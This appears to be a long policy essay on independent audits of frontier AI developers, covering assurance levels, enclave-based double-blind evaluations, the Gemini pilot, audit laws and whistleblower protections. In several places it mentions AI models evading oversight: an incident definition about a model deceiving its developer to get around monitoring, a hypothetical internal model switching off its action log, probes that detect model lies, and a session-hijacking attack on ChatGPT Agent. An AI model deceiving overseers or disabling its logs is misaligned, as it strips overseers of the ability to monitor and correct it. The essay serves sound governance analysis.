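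| **Adverse** | The errors make the accounts as a whole misleading | The claim is false, because most agents run without the monitor |
| **Disclaimer** | The missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, so she gives no opinion | The developer withheld the monitoring records, and we cannot say whether the claim is true |

The disclaimer would probably be the most useful of the four audit opinions for AI, because an auditor who is refused access can still publish a result. The US securities regulator generally does not accept a listed company's accounts with a disclaimer or an adverse opinion, so a company that withholds evidence from its auditor faces serious consequences. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. METR's redaction summary statement can also be qualified, but it covers only what the company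 removed from the report and is not an overall verdict on the company's claims.

Financial auditing is an imperfect comparison because a listed company publishes the accounts that its auditor's opinion refers to, while an AI developer may never publish the claim that its auditor checks. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed its thresholds for biological risk. An auditor who had seen them could confirm that a model stayed below them, but readers would not know how much danger OpenAI was prepared to accept. The developer therefore has to publish a fairly precise claim, even if the evidence stays private.

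### Standards, liability and inspection

Investors have three main reasons to believe an auditor they have never met. She must follow detailed shared standards, people who lose money because of a careless audit can sometimes sue her, and an outside body inspects her work. In the US, that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

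AI auditing has only the beginnings of shared standards. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, such as adequate access and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". AEF-1 does not specify how much evidence an auditor needs before calling a safeguard adequate, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced sufficiently detailed criteria that are generally accepted. Two competent auditors could therefore follow the rules and still reach opposite conclusions about the same monitor.

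Liability currently protects developers more than the public. An evaluator that leaks a secret breaks its contract, but someone harmed by a model it wrongly called safe would probably have difficulty suing the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer could sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price. Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so they might sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems. The proposed remedy is legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, with careless auditors still liable.

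Nobody inspects AI auditors the way the PCAOB inspects accountants. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit that would set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could test an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. Governments would approve its standards, and several governments could appoint and remove board members. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make it harder for either industry to control the board.

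AVERI expects to do some of this work itself until such a body exists, but it can only apply what Brundage calls "soft pressure". Its independence therefore matters. It raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, and no donor provides more than half of its funding. The donors include foundations, an AI insurer, and current and former employees of AI companies. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. This policy prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain: an insurer would benefit if audits became common, and employees of AI companies often own shares in them. Still, employees who pay for more scrutiny of their own industry are unlikely to want lenient audits.

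### The missing billions at Wirecard

Standards, liability and inspection did not prevent the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in June 2020. The accounting firm EY had given Wirecard's accounts unqualified opinions for about a decade, up to and including 2018. When EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, it emerged that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's reported assets, probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking directly with the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion.

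People who read EY's opinion could not have known this, because the evidence for that cash balance was in the working papers. The opinion may even have made them less suspicious than they would have been without an audit. When journalists published evidence of false accounting in 2019, Wirecard's defenders could answer that EY had approved the accounts.

The consequences for EY came late and were fairly mild. An investigator appointed by the German parliament examined EY's work, but his report stayed classified until the newspaper Handelsblatt published it in November 2021. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of listed companies and similar clients. German law at the time capped an auditor's liability for negligently auditing a listed company at €4 million.

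EY's mistake was to accept evidence from the company it was checking and from a trustee who was not independent enough, and the public couldn't see this because the file was confidential. AI evaluators often accept a developer's evidence too, but the better ones admit it. METR, for example, has told readers when its judgements relied on figures from Anthropic or OpenAI. An auditor who publishes an opinion on an AI system should at least disclose this kind of reliance, and can explain how they know each important fact without revealing the underlying documents.

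### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor relied on the company. The costs in the table are rough guesses, and the last row gives the group's expectations in January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
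| **Access** | Questions to several versions of one model; some internal documents | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff from several departments | All model internals; any system, decision or relevant employee | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections |
| **Possible conclusion** | "We found no sign in three weeks that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules" | "We can see all major training runs, and there are no large hidden ones" | "The company keeps to the agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat" |
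| **What it can miss** | Hidden abilities; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| **Cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
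| **Feasible** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

The cost estimate for AAL-1 may be too low for work on AI agents, since the Hugging Face investigators' free model use alone was worth about $400,000.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers whose models are at most a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier, such as those that released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Both recommendations are modest, since auditors at these levels can find mistakes and sloppy work but are unlikely to uncover deliberate fraud. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could well miss a fraud like Wirecard's.

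The word "audit" may also overstate the scrutiny involved at the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call such work an audit, though they include it because it is better evidence than a company's own assessment and because developers can begin with it immediately. Those are fair reasons for developers to do it, but a customer who reads that a model has "passed an audit" may not notice that the auditor took most of the company's statements on trust. The company should therefore state the level wherever it advertises the result.

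OpenAI's November agreements fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo's four-month assessment, with access to training data and monitoring systems, resembles AAL-2. But an auditor at that level would also check how the company made its decisions, which none of the four assessors will do. Transluce's six-week assessment is closer to AAL-1, although some of its access goes beyond that level.

Brundage and colleagues also list what an audit report should contain. The auditor should describe what she examined, what she excluded and why, and any access she was refused. She should state the assurance level, her conclusions with any reservations, her reasoning and her recommendations. The public should get at least a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could write a longer summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disagreements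 about redactions.

A company that writes its own summary can choose what to emphasize, much as it does in a system card. An auditor's attestation limits this only if she is free to withhold it and to say publicly that she has. An auditor bound by OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms would need OpenAI's written approval to announce her refusal.

### How much an auditor needs to see

A high assurance level requires more than deep access, because an auditor with a model's full weights may have only two days to study them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it and time for testing separately, and combines the first two into three access levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial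 information, would suit a release with a significant jump in abilities. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, might be appropriate if the decision to release the model depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues devised the levels partly because companies are expected to give evaluators "appropriate" access under the EU's code of practice, which doesn't define the term. They believe AL1 corresponds to the code's "best practice" and AL2 to its "state of the art". More access and time should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, but Apollo and the UK institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

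An auditor may be able to replace some access with other resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how many of the audited model's internal layers a probe could see (ℓ), how many queries it could make (n) and how large it was (p). For each combination, they recorded the best performance, P(ℓ, n, p), by any of their probe designs. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

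In the first of three tasks, the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for this task and found that extra queries and larger probes helped more than seeing a model's internals. So an auditor who suspects a model of discrimination could let the developer keep the model's internals secret in exchange for more queries.

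The second task was to detect a developer that cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this task. The third task was to use probes to recognise lies told by four large language models. Access to one internal layer helped a great deal, and further layers added little. For kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data, more access did not always help, but a larger probe did.

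Goyal and colleagues present these results as a template for studying other audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny by current standards, and a better method might achieve more with the same access. All three tasks also concern a model's outputs, and an auditor cannot learn by querying a model whether managers waited for the safety tests before approving its release. Still, the results suggest that developers and auditors should agree on the question before negotiating access.

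### A test that neither side can read

Some conflicts over access may have a technical solution. The evaluator could keep its questions private, and the developer its model, if both sent them to a secure enclave. This is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how such a test works:

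1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
2. While the software loads, the chip computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprints with a secret key derived from numbers the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed list is called an attestation.
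3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts. Ideally, anyone can rebuild this software from public source code and get the same fingerprints. Each side also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
4. If necessary, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
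5. The developer uploads the real model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the real questions and the code that analyses the answers.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. It may black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to the recipients they chose. The memory key disappears when the enclave shuts down.

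The sixth step solves the hardest problem, which is that the enclave guarantees only that the agreed code runs, and that code could contain an instruction to copy the evaluator's questions. She doesn't have to understand the redacted passages as long as she knows that they only perform operations such as adding and multiplying numbers.

An enclave also makes it harder to cheat by answering a different question from the one the evaluator asked, because both sides can check which software produced the answers. It can't show that the questions were good. It also doesn't prove that customers use the same model the developer uploaded, although related methods may be able to. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype meant to let users verify that the model they are interacting with complies with agreed requirements.

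Brundage and colleagues list hardware attestation as one method for AAL-4, but a single test in an enclave does not reach that level. An auditor at AAL-4 would also have to make sure the company has no other models hidden elsewhere.

### The Gemini pilot

The method had its first real trial in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from the previous year. AVERI tested it on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had kept in reserve and that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions on harmful content in a Singaporean context. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software the parties use to submit and approve code, and the tests ran on Google's cloud.

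An earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK institute involved no secrets, since it used GPT-2, a model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public dataset. In the 2026 pilot, both sides had confidential material to protect. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA measurements showing a computing overhead below 5%. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing.

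The protection in the pilot was less complete than designed. Google's model relied on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all of that code and knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not reproduce every version of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

This last weakness matters because an enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire against them. In the pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model. Writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". There is no sign that Google tried to see them, but AVERI still had to trust it to some extent. Using another company's cloud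 and an independent verification service would have strengthened the claim. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, but the report describes these shortcomings openly.

The pilot also used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as the next step. Until those work, the method will be less available for the largest models, which people worry about most.

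If secrecy on both sides keeps the developer from seeing the questions or the answers, the developer can't check whether the evaluator graded the answers fairly. It could reasonably object to a bad score, but the evaluator could not show it the evidence without revealing the test. An inspector with access to the evaluator's file could settle the dispute, as the PCAOB can in financial auditing.

The public learned from the pilot that the method works, but not how safe the model is. MINT reports that AVERI, which took no payment for the work, graded the answers, gave Google a confidential report and published no score. This arrangement was reasonable for a first trial, since the purpose was to test the enclave and few people were waiting for a verdict on a small model from 2025. But the pilot shows that an audit can protect the developer's model and the evaluator's questions without anyone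 outside learning the result.

The same technology could make a result harder to suppress. The two sides could program the enclave to send the final score straight to a regulator or a public register, so neither could see the score and then withhold it. But the developer would have to agree to this beforehand, and whoever hosts the enclave could still switch it off before the test finishes.

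## Laws that require audits and who may read them

A developer can refuse a voluntary audit, or accept one on condition that few people read the result. A law can remove both options. Since 2024, the EU and three American states have passed laws that address outside evaluators of AI models, but only Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo a yearly audit, starting in 2028. The developer will still choose the auditor and make the redactions.

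The table also covers a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, and two laws from other fields under which companies already publish audits.

| | Who must undergo an audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who receives the full report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | Developers that signed the code need an external evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions | Developer | Developer; the EU's AI Office as far as confidentiality agreements allow | A summary, if it helps to assess or reduce the risk |
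| **California SB 53** | Nobody | – | – | The developer's safety framework and a note on how far outsiders took part in tests |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Nobody | – | – | Much the same as in California |
| **California SB 813** | Nobody; the state approves auditors | Developer, if it wants an audit | Whoever the contract names | Nothing about particular audits |
| **California AB 1405** | Nobody; the state registers auditors | Whoever orders the audit | The audited company | The auditor's registration details |
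| **Illinois SB 315** | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developer | Developer | A redacted report and a summary |
| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | Large developers every year; the largest also every six months | Apparently the developer; for the six-monthly reviews, from a licensed group | Developer and an under secretary in the Commerce Department | A redacted report and a summary of the yearly audit |
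| **EU Digital Services Act** | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Platform | The European Commission and a national regulator | The report without confidential passages |
| **New York City Local Law 144** | Employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions | Employer | Employer | A summary of the results |

### Europe's code and its exceptions

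The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce serious dangers. It presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act leaves open whether outsiders take part. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and those that signed its safety chapter must have independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or the company looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. Only a few dozen such organisations exist in the world, so the second exception, though it sounds like a loophole, will sometimes be justified.

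The developer picks the evaluators and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. That report should also include the evaluators' own reports, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer could in principle sign a strict non-disclosure agreement with an evaluator and then cite it to justify leaving out the evaluator's report. The AI Office can still demand documents or appoint independent experts to test the model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. But the Commission can use these powers well only if it suspects that something is missing.

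The public gets at most a summary, which developers publish only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

The code provides more access and protection for people who test models already on the market. Developers who sign the code promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to the model's chain of thought where there is one. They also promise not to sue these evaluators or cut them off for publishing their findings, if the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure policy, which may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that scholars asked for in 2024, and they set a deadline, which OpenAI's approval clause did not. They do not help evaluators who found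 a fault in an unreleased model, and they do not bind Meta, which refused to sign.

### Transparency without audits in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also state to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and does not require audits either.

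In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors, again without requiring anyone to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result. Each must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods and funding, but legislators will not learn what it found at any company. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Companies have one legal reason to take part. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that an audit met the state's standards, although this does not decide the case. A company that wants an audit mainly for use in court will presumably look for a friendly auditor, so the agency's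 power to withdraw an organisation's designation is important.

AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That probably includes checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework but not testing whether a model can break into a computer, so much of the work that METR or SecureBio does may fall outside the law. Registered auditors may not examine systems they designed, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Apollo, for example, probably could not audit a company's use of the monitoring tool that Apollo sells.

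The auditor's report must list what she did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or in her access. Readers of voluntary evaluations have often had no such list. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, which does not have to show it to anyone.

An earlier draft of the bill, as summarised by the California State Assembly, would have let auditors disclose confidential information only with the company's written permission or in a few listed situations, such as an official inquiry from a government regulator. The final text has no such rule. It neither bars auditors from disclosing confidential information nor gives them a clear right to answer a regulator's questions, so what they may disclose will depend on their contracts.

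### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require large AI developers to undergo outside audits. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that the state House passed it unanimously.

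The developer hires and may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality.

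The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models it uses only internally. She also assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good. She can check a promise to monitor every internal agent by counting the agents that are not monitored, but she will have trouble finding a violation if the developer promises monitoring only "where appropriate". Since the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, developers have some reason to promise less.

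Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Leaving unmarked gaps, as OpenAI could in the public summary of its monitoring review, would therefore be illegal.

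The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the law's weakness is that they too get it only "with redactions". Elsewhere, the law exempts unredacted reports held by these authorities from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected some to reach them, perhaps through an investigation. However, the law does not require developers to hand over unredacted reports routinely.

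Suppose an auditor finds that the monitor covers only 60% of a developer's internal agents, although the framework promises to cover all of them. The developer redacts the figure, citing cybersecurity. The public learns that there was a deviation, but not its size. The attorney general, who reads the same page, can't tell whether the redaction was necessary and may not be able to find out from the auditor, whose contract probably forbids her to answer voluntarily. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the framework, so the developer can't legally claim full compliance in its summary, but someone would have to notice a false claim before the law could be enforced.

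The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers it is trivial. Only the attorney general can sue.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but its definition would have excluded much of what happened in 2026. All but one of the listed incidents involve death, bodily injury or damage above $1 billion. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. The attack on Hugging Face might have, but OpenAI could have disputed this until after the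 72-hour deadline.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would correct the main weakness of the Illinois law by giving a federal official the unredacted text. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of its last update in September. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

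The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises the other terms. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to undergo a yearly audit and publish a redacted version of it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to let a licensed organisation examine them every six months. After each examination, the developer would have 14 days to respond and the examiner another 7 to give an opinion, and a report would go to the under secretary within 30 days. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

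Some of the bill's details favour the companies. In the reports that accompany new models, developers could redact "risk-prevention mechanisms" as well as the usual trade secrets, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If developers read this broadly, they could remove almost any description of a safeguard, including the fact that it failed. Licensed examiners would also have wide immunity from lawsuits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This would protect even careless examiners, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted legal protection only for auditors who follow good practice. The main check on examiners would therefore have to be the government's power to withdraw their licences.

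The bill would also bar states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for mandatory independent audits but wanted states to remain free to demand more. If Congress enacts weak redaction rules and blocks states from improving on them, those rules will limit what readers can see in every state. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with that law instead, provided its audit requirements are at least equivalent to the state's.

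### What European platforms already publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. A platform may not use the same audit firm for more than ten years in a row, or hire a firm that sold it related services in the previous 12 months. The auditor's overall opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

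The platform must publish the audit report and this explanation within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information, or details that would create security weaknesses or harm users. If it does, it must send the complete report to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is based, with its reasons for each removal. The platform first decides what to redact, as in Illinois, but officials can check its decisions against the full text.

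The first reports appeared in late November 2024, many of them by large accounting firms. Auditors assessed compliance one obligation at a time, and many found violations. A user can learn that an auditor thought a platform handled complaints badly, which is more than outsiders usually learn about an AI company's internal procedures. The reports are less useful on the hardest subjects. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, which tended to be the ones people most wanted to know about. Auditors can also more easily check whether a platform has a complaints form than whether it has properly assessed its effect on elections or teenagers.

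The Commission still conducts its own investigations alongside the audits. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened about a year before the first audits appeared.

AI chatbots have come under the DSA mostly through the platforms that contain them. X, for example, is a designated platform, so it has to assess the risks of adding the chatbot Grok, and the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether it had done so. OpenAI said ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for designation. But the audit duty applies only once the Commission formally designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. A designated chatbot's audit would cover its compliance with the DSA,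 which deals with matters such as illegal content and risks to users, so the auditor would have little reason to examine unreleased agents that the chatbot's developer uses internally.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Experience with New York City's Local Law 144 suggests that companies can easily ignore a duty to publish audits. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law's requirement that employers using automated tools to screen candidates have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias, and post a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. Only 18, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit.

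The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Each employer decides whether its tool influences hiring enough to fall under the rule, and an employer that uses no such tool has nothing to post. The public cannot distinguish an employer that does not need an audit from one that ignored the law or withheld an audit because it disliked the results.

The city had not done much better than the students, according to a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Complaints were never likely to expose many violations, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

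Illinois avoids part of this difficulty. Large developers must register with the state from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of them. In 2028 anyone will be able to check which developers on the list have posted an audit. The list will probably have fewer than ten names, so this will take an afternoon. But the difficulty returns if a developer fails to register, and outsiders cannot easily verify how much computing power a company used for a model.

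### Telling the government but not the public

Because the redacted report tells the public so little, there is a good case for dropping it and letting a government read everything. A government institute can judge how dangerous a transcript about a pathogen is and keep it secret. It can compare developers, which METR avoided doing in its report on four companies. It can warn one developer about a fault in another's model without revealing whose model it was. Companies may also be franker if their answers will not appear in the press.

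Private findings from the US and British institutes have led OpenAI to make changes. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to changes.

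These cases were easy because OpenAI wanted to fix the faults and could do so with little effort. The institutes work by agreement with developers and cannot order a company to delay a release, so a finding that would take a developer months to address is much less certain to lead to a change. Secrecy also removes the public pressure that might have helped. The government could acquire the power to order delays, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary some of it, but he would also have to be willing to use it against companies whose success his government may regard as a national interest.

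Political priorities can change quickly. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute and directed it more towards standards and national security. The US government also blocked early British access to American models until October 2026. During the block, anyone in Britain who relied on UK AISI to examine new American models before their release depended on a decision in Washington that British voters could not influence. Readers in both countries could have read a published report.

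Citizens also cannot judge whether a regulator does its job if they never see what it knew. Suppose auditors send a government 24 serious findings in a year, and two years later one of the faults causes a disaster. The government may have acted on 23 findings and misjudged one, or it may have filed all 24 unread. Voters should respond very differently in these two cases, but they could not tell which had happened. Freedom of information laws would not help, because the Illinois act exempts incident reports, auditors' working papers and risk assessments of internal models from disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar exemption.

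A government could make itself accountable without disclosing secrets by publishing how many serious findings it received, how many the developers had repaired and how many were still open after six months. Illinois will publish a similar anonymised report on incidents each year from 2029, but not on its audits. The DSA's arrangement seems better than either extreme because the regulator reads everything and can challenge redactions, and the public reads enough to notice if the regulator does nothing.

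### Whistleblowers inside and outside the company

Someone may reveal a finding even when neither the contract nor the law allows it. Several laws protect people who do this, but most cover the developer's employees and not the auditor's staff.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess risks, manage safety or respond to incidents, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. A developer may not use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and it may not punish them for doing so. Illinois has copied the rule. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

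The protection covers only disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Disclosures to journalists and outside evaluators are not covered, so an OpenAI engineer who reveals too much to METR cannot rely on these sections, even if OpenAI invited METR to investigate.

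It is doubtful whether an auditor's own staff can use these laws. Illinois defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". Read literally, that includes many people at METR, because the definition doesn't specify whose employee it means. But the law also requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, for instance with a workplace notice, which suggests that legislators had only the developer's own staff in mind. An evaluator would take a considerable risk by relying on the literal reading before a court had confirmed it.

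Under AB 1405, an auditor may not stop its employees from telling the authorities that the auditor is breaking the rules, but the law does not protect them if they discover that a developer is hiding a dangerous fault.

Federal law is somewhat more helpful. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees, contractors and consultants from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not clearly prevent a developer from suing for breach of contract, and a model's dangerous behaviour is often legal, so reporting it may not be protected. California and Illinois now make it illegal for a developer to mislead the public about its safety framework, which indirectly widens the federal protection. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids using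 a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting possible securities violations to the commission, which would matter if a developer had misled its investors about a fault.

The EU gives outside evaluators the strongest protection. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. Someone who reports a violation to the authorities does not breach a duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary, and no contract can waive this right. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive also protects the organisation they work for, so a developer may not cancel an evaluator's contract in retaliation, though the directive apparently does not stop the developer from declining to offer another.

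The evaluator in the earlier example finds in March that an internal model sometimes switches off the log of its actions. If she works in the EU and has reason to believe that the developer is violating the AI Act, she can probably tell the AI Office even if her contract forbids it. In California or Illinois, she could reveal trade secrets to the attorney general in confidence if she suspected a violation of the law, but she might still be sued for breaching her contract. If the developer has broken no law, none of these American rules clearly protects her. An engineer on the developer's safety team who knew about the same fault could report it once she had reasonable cause to believe that it posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.
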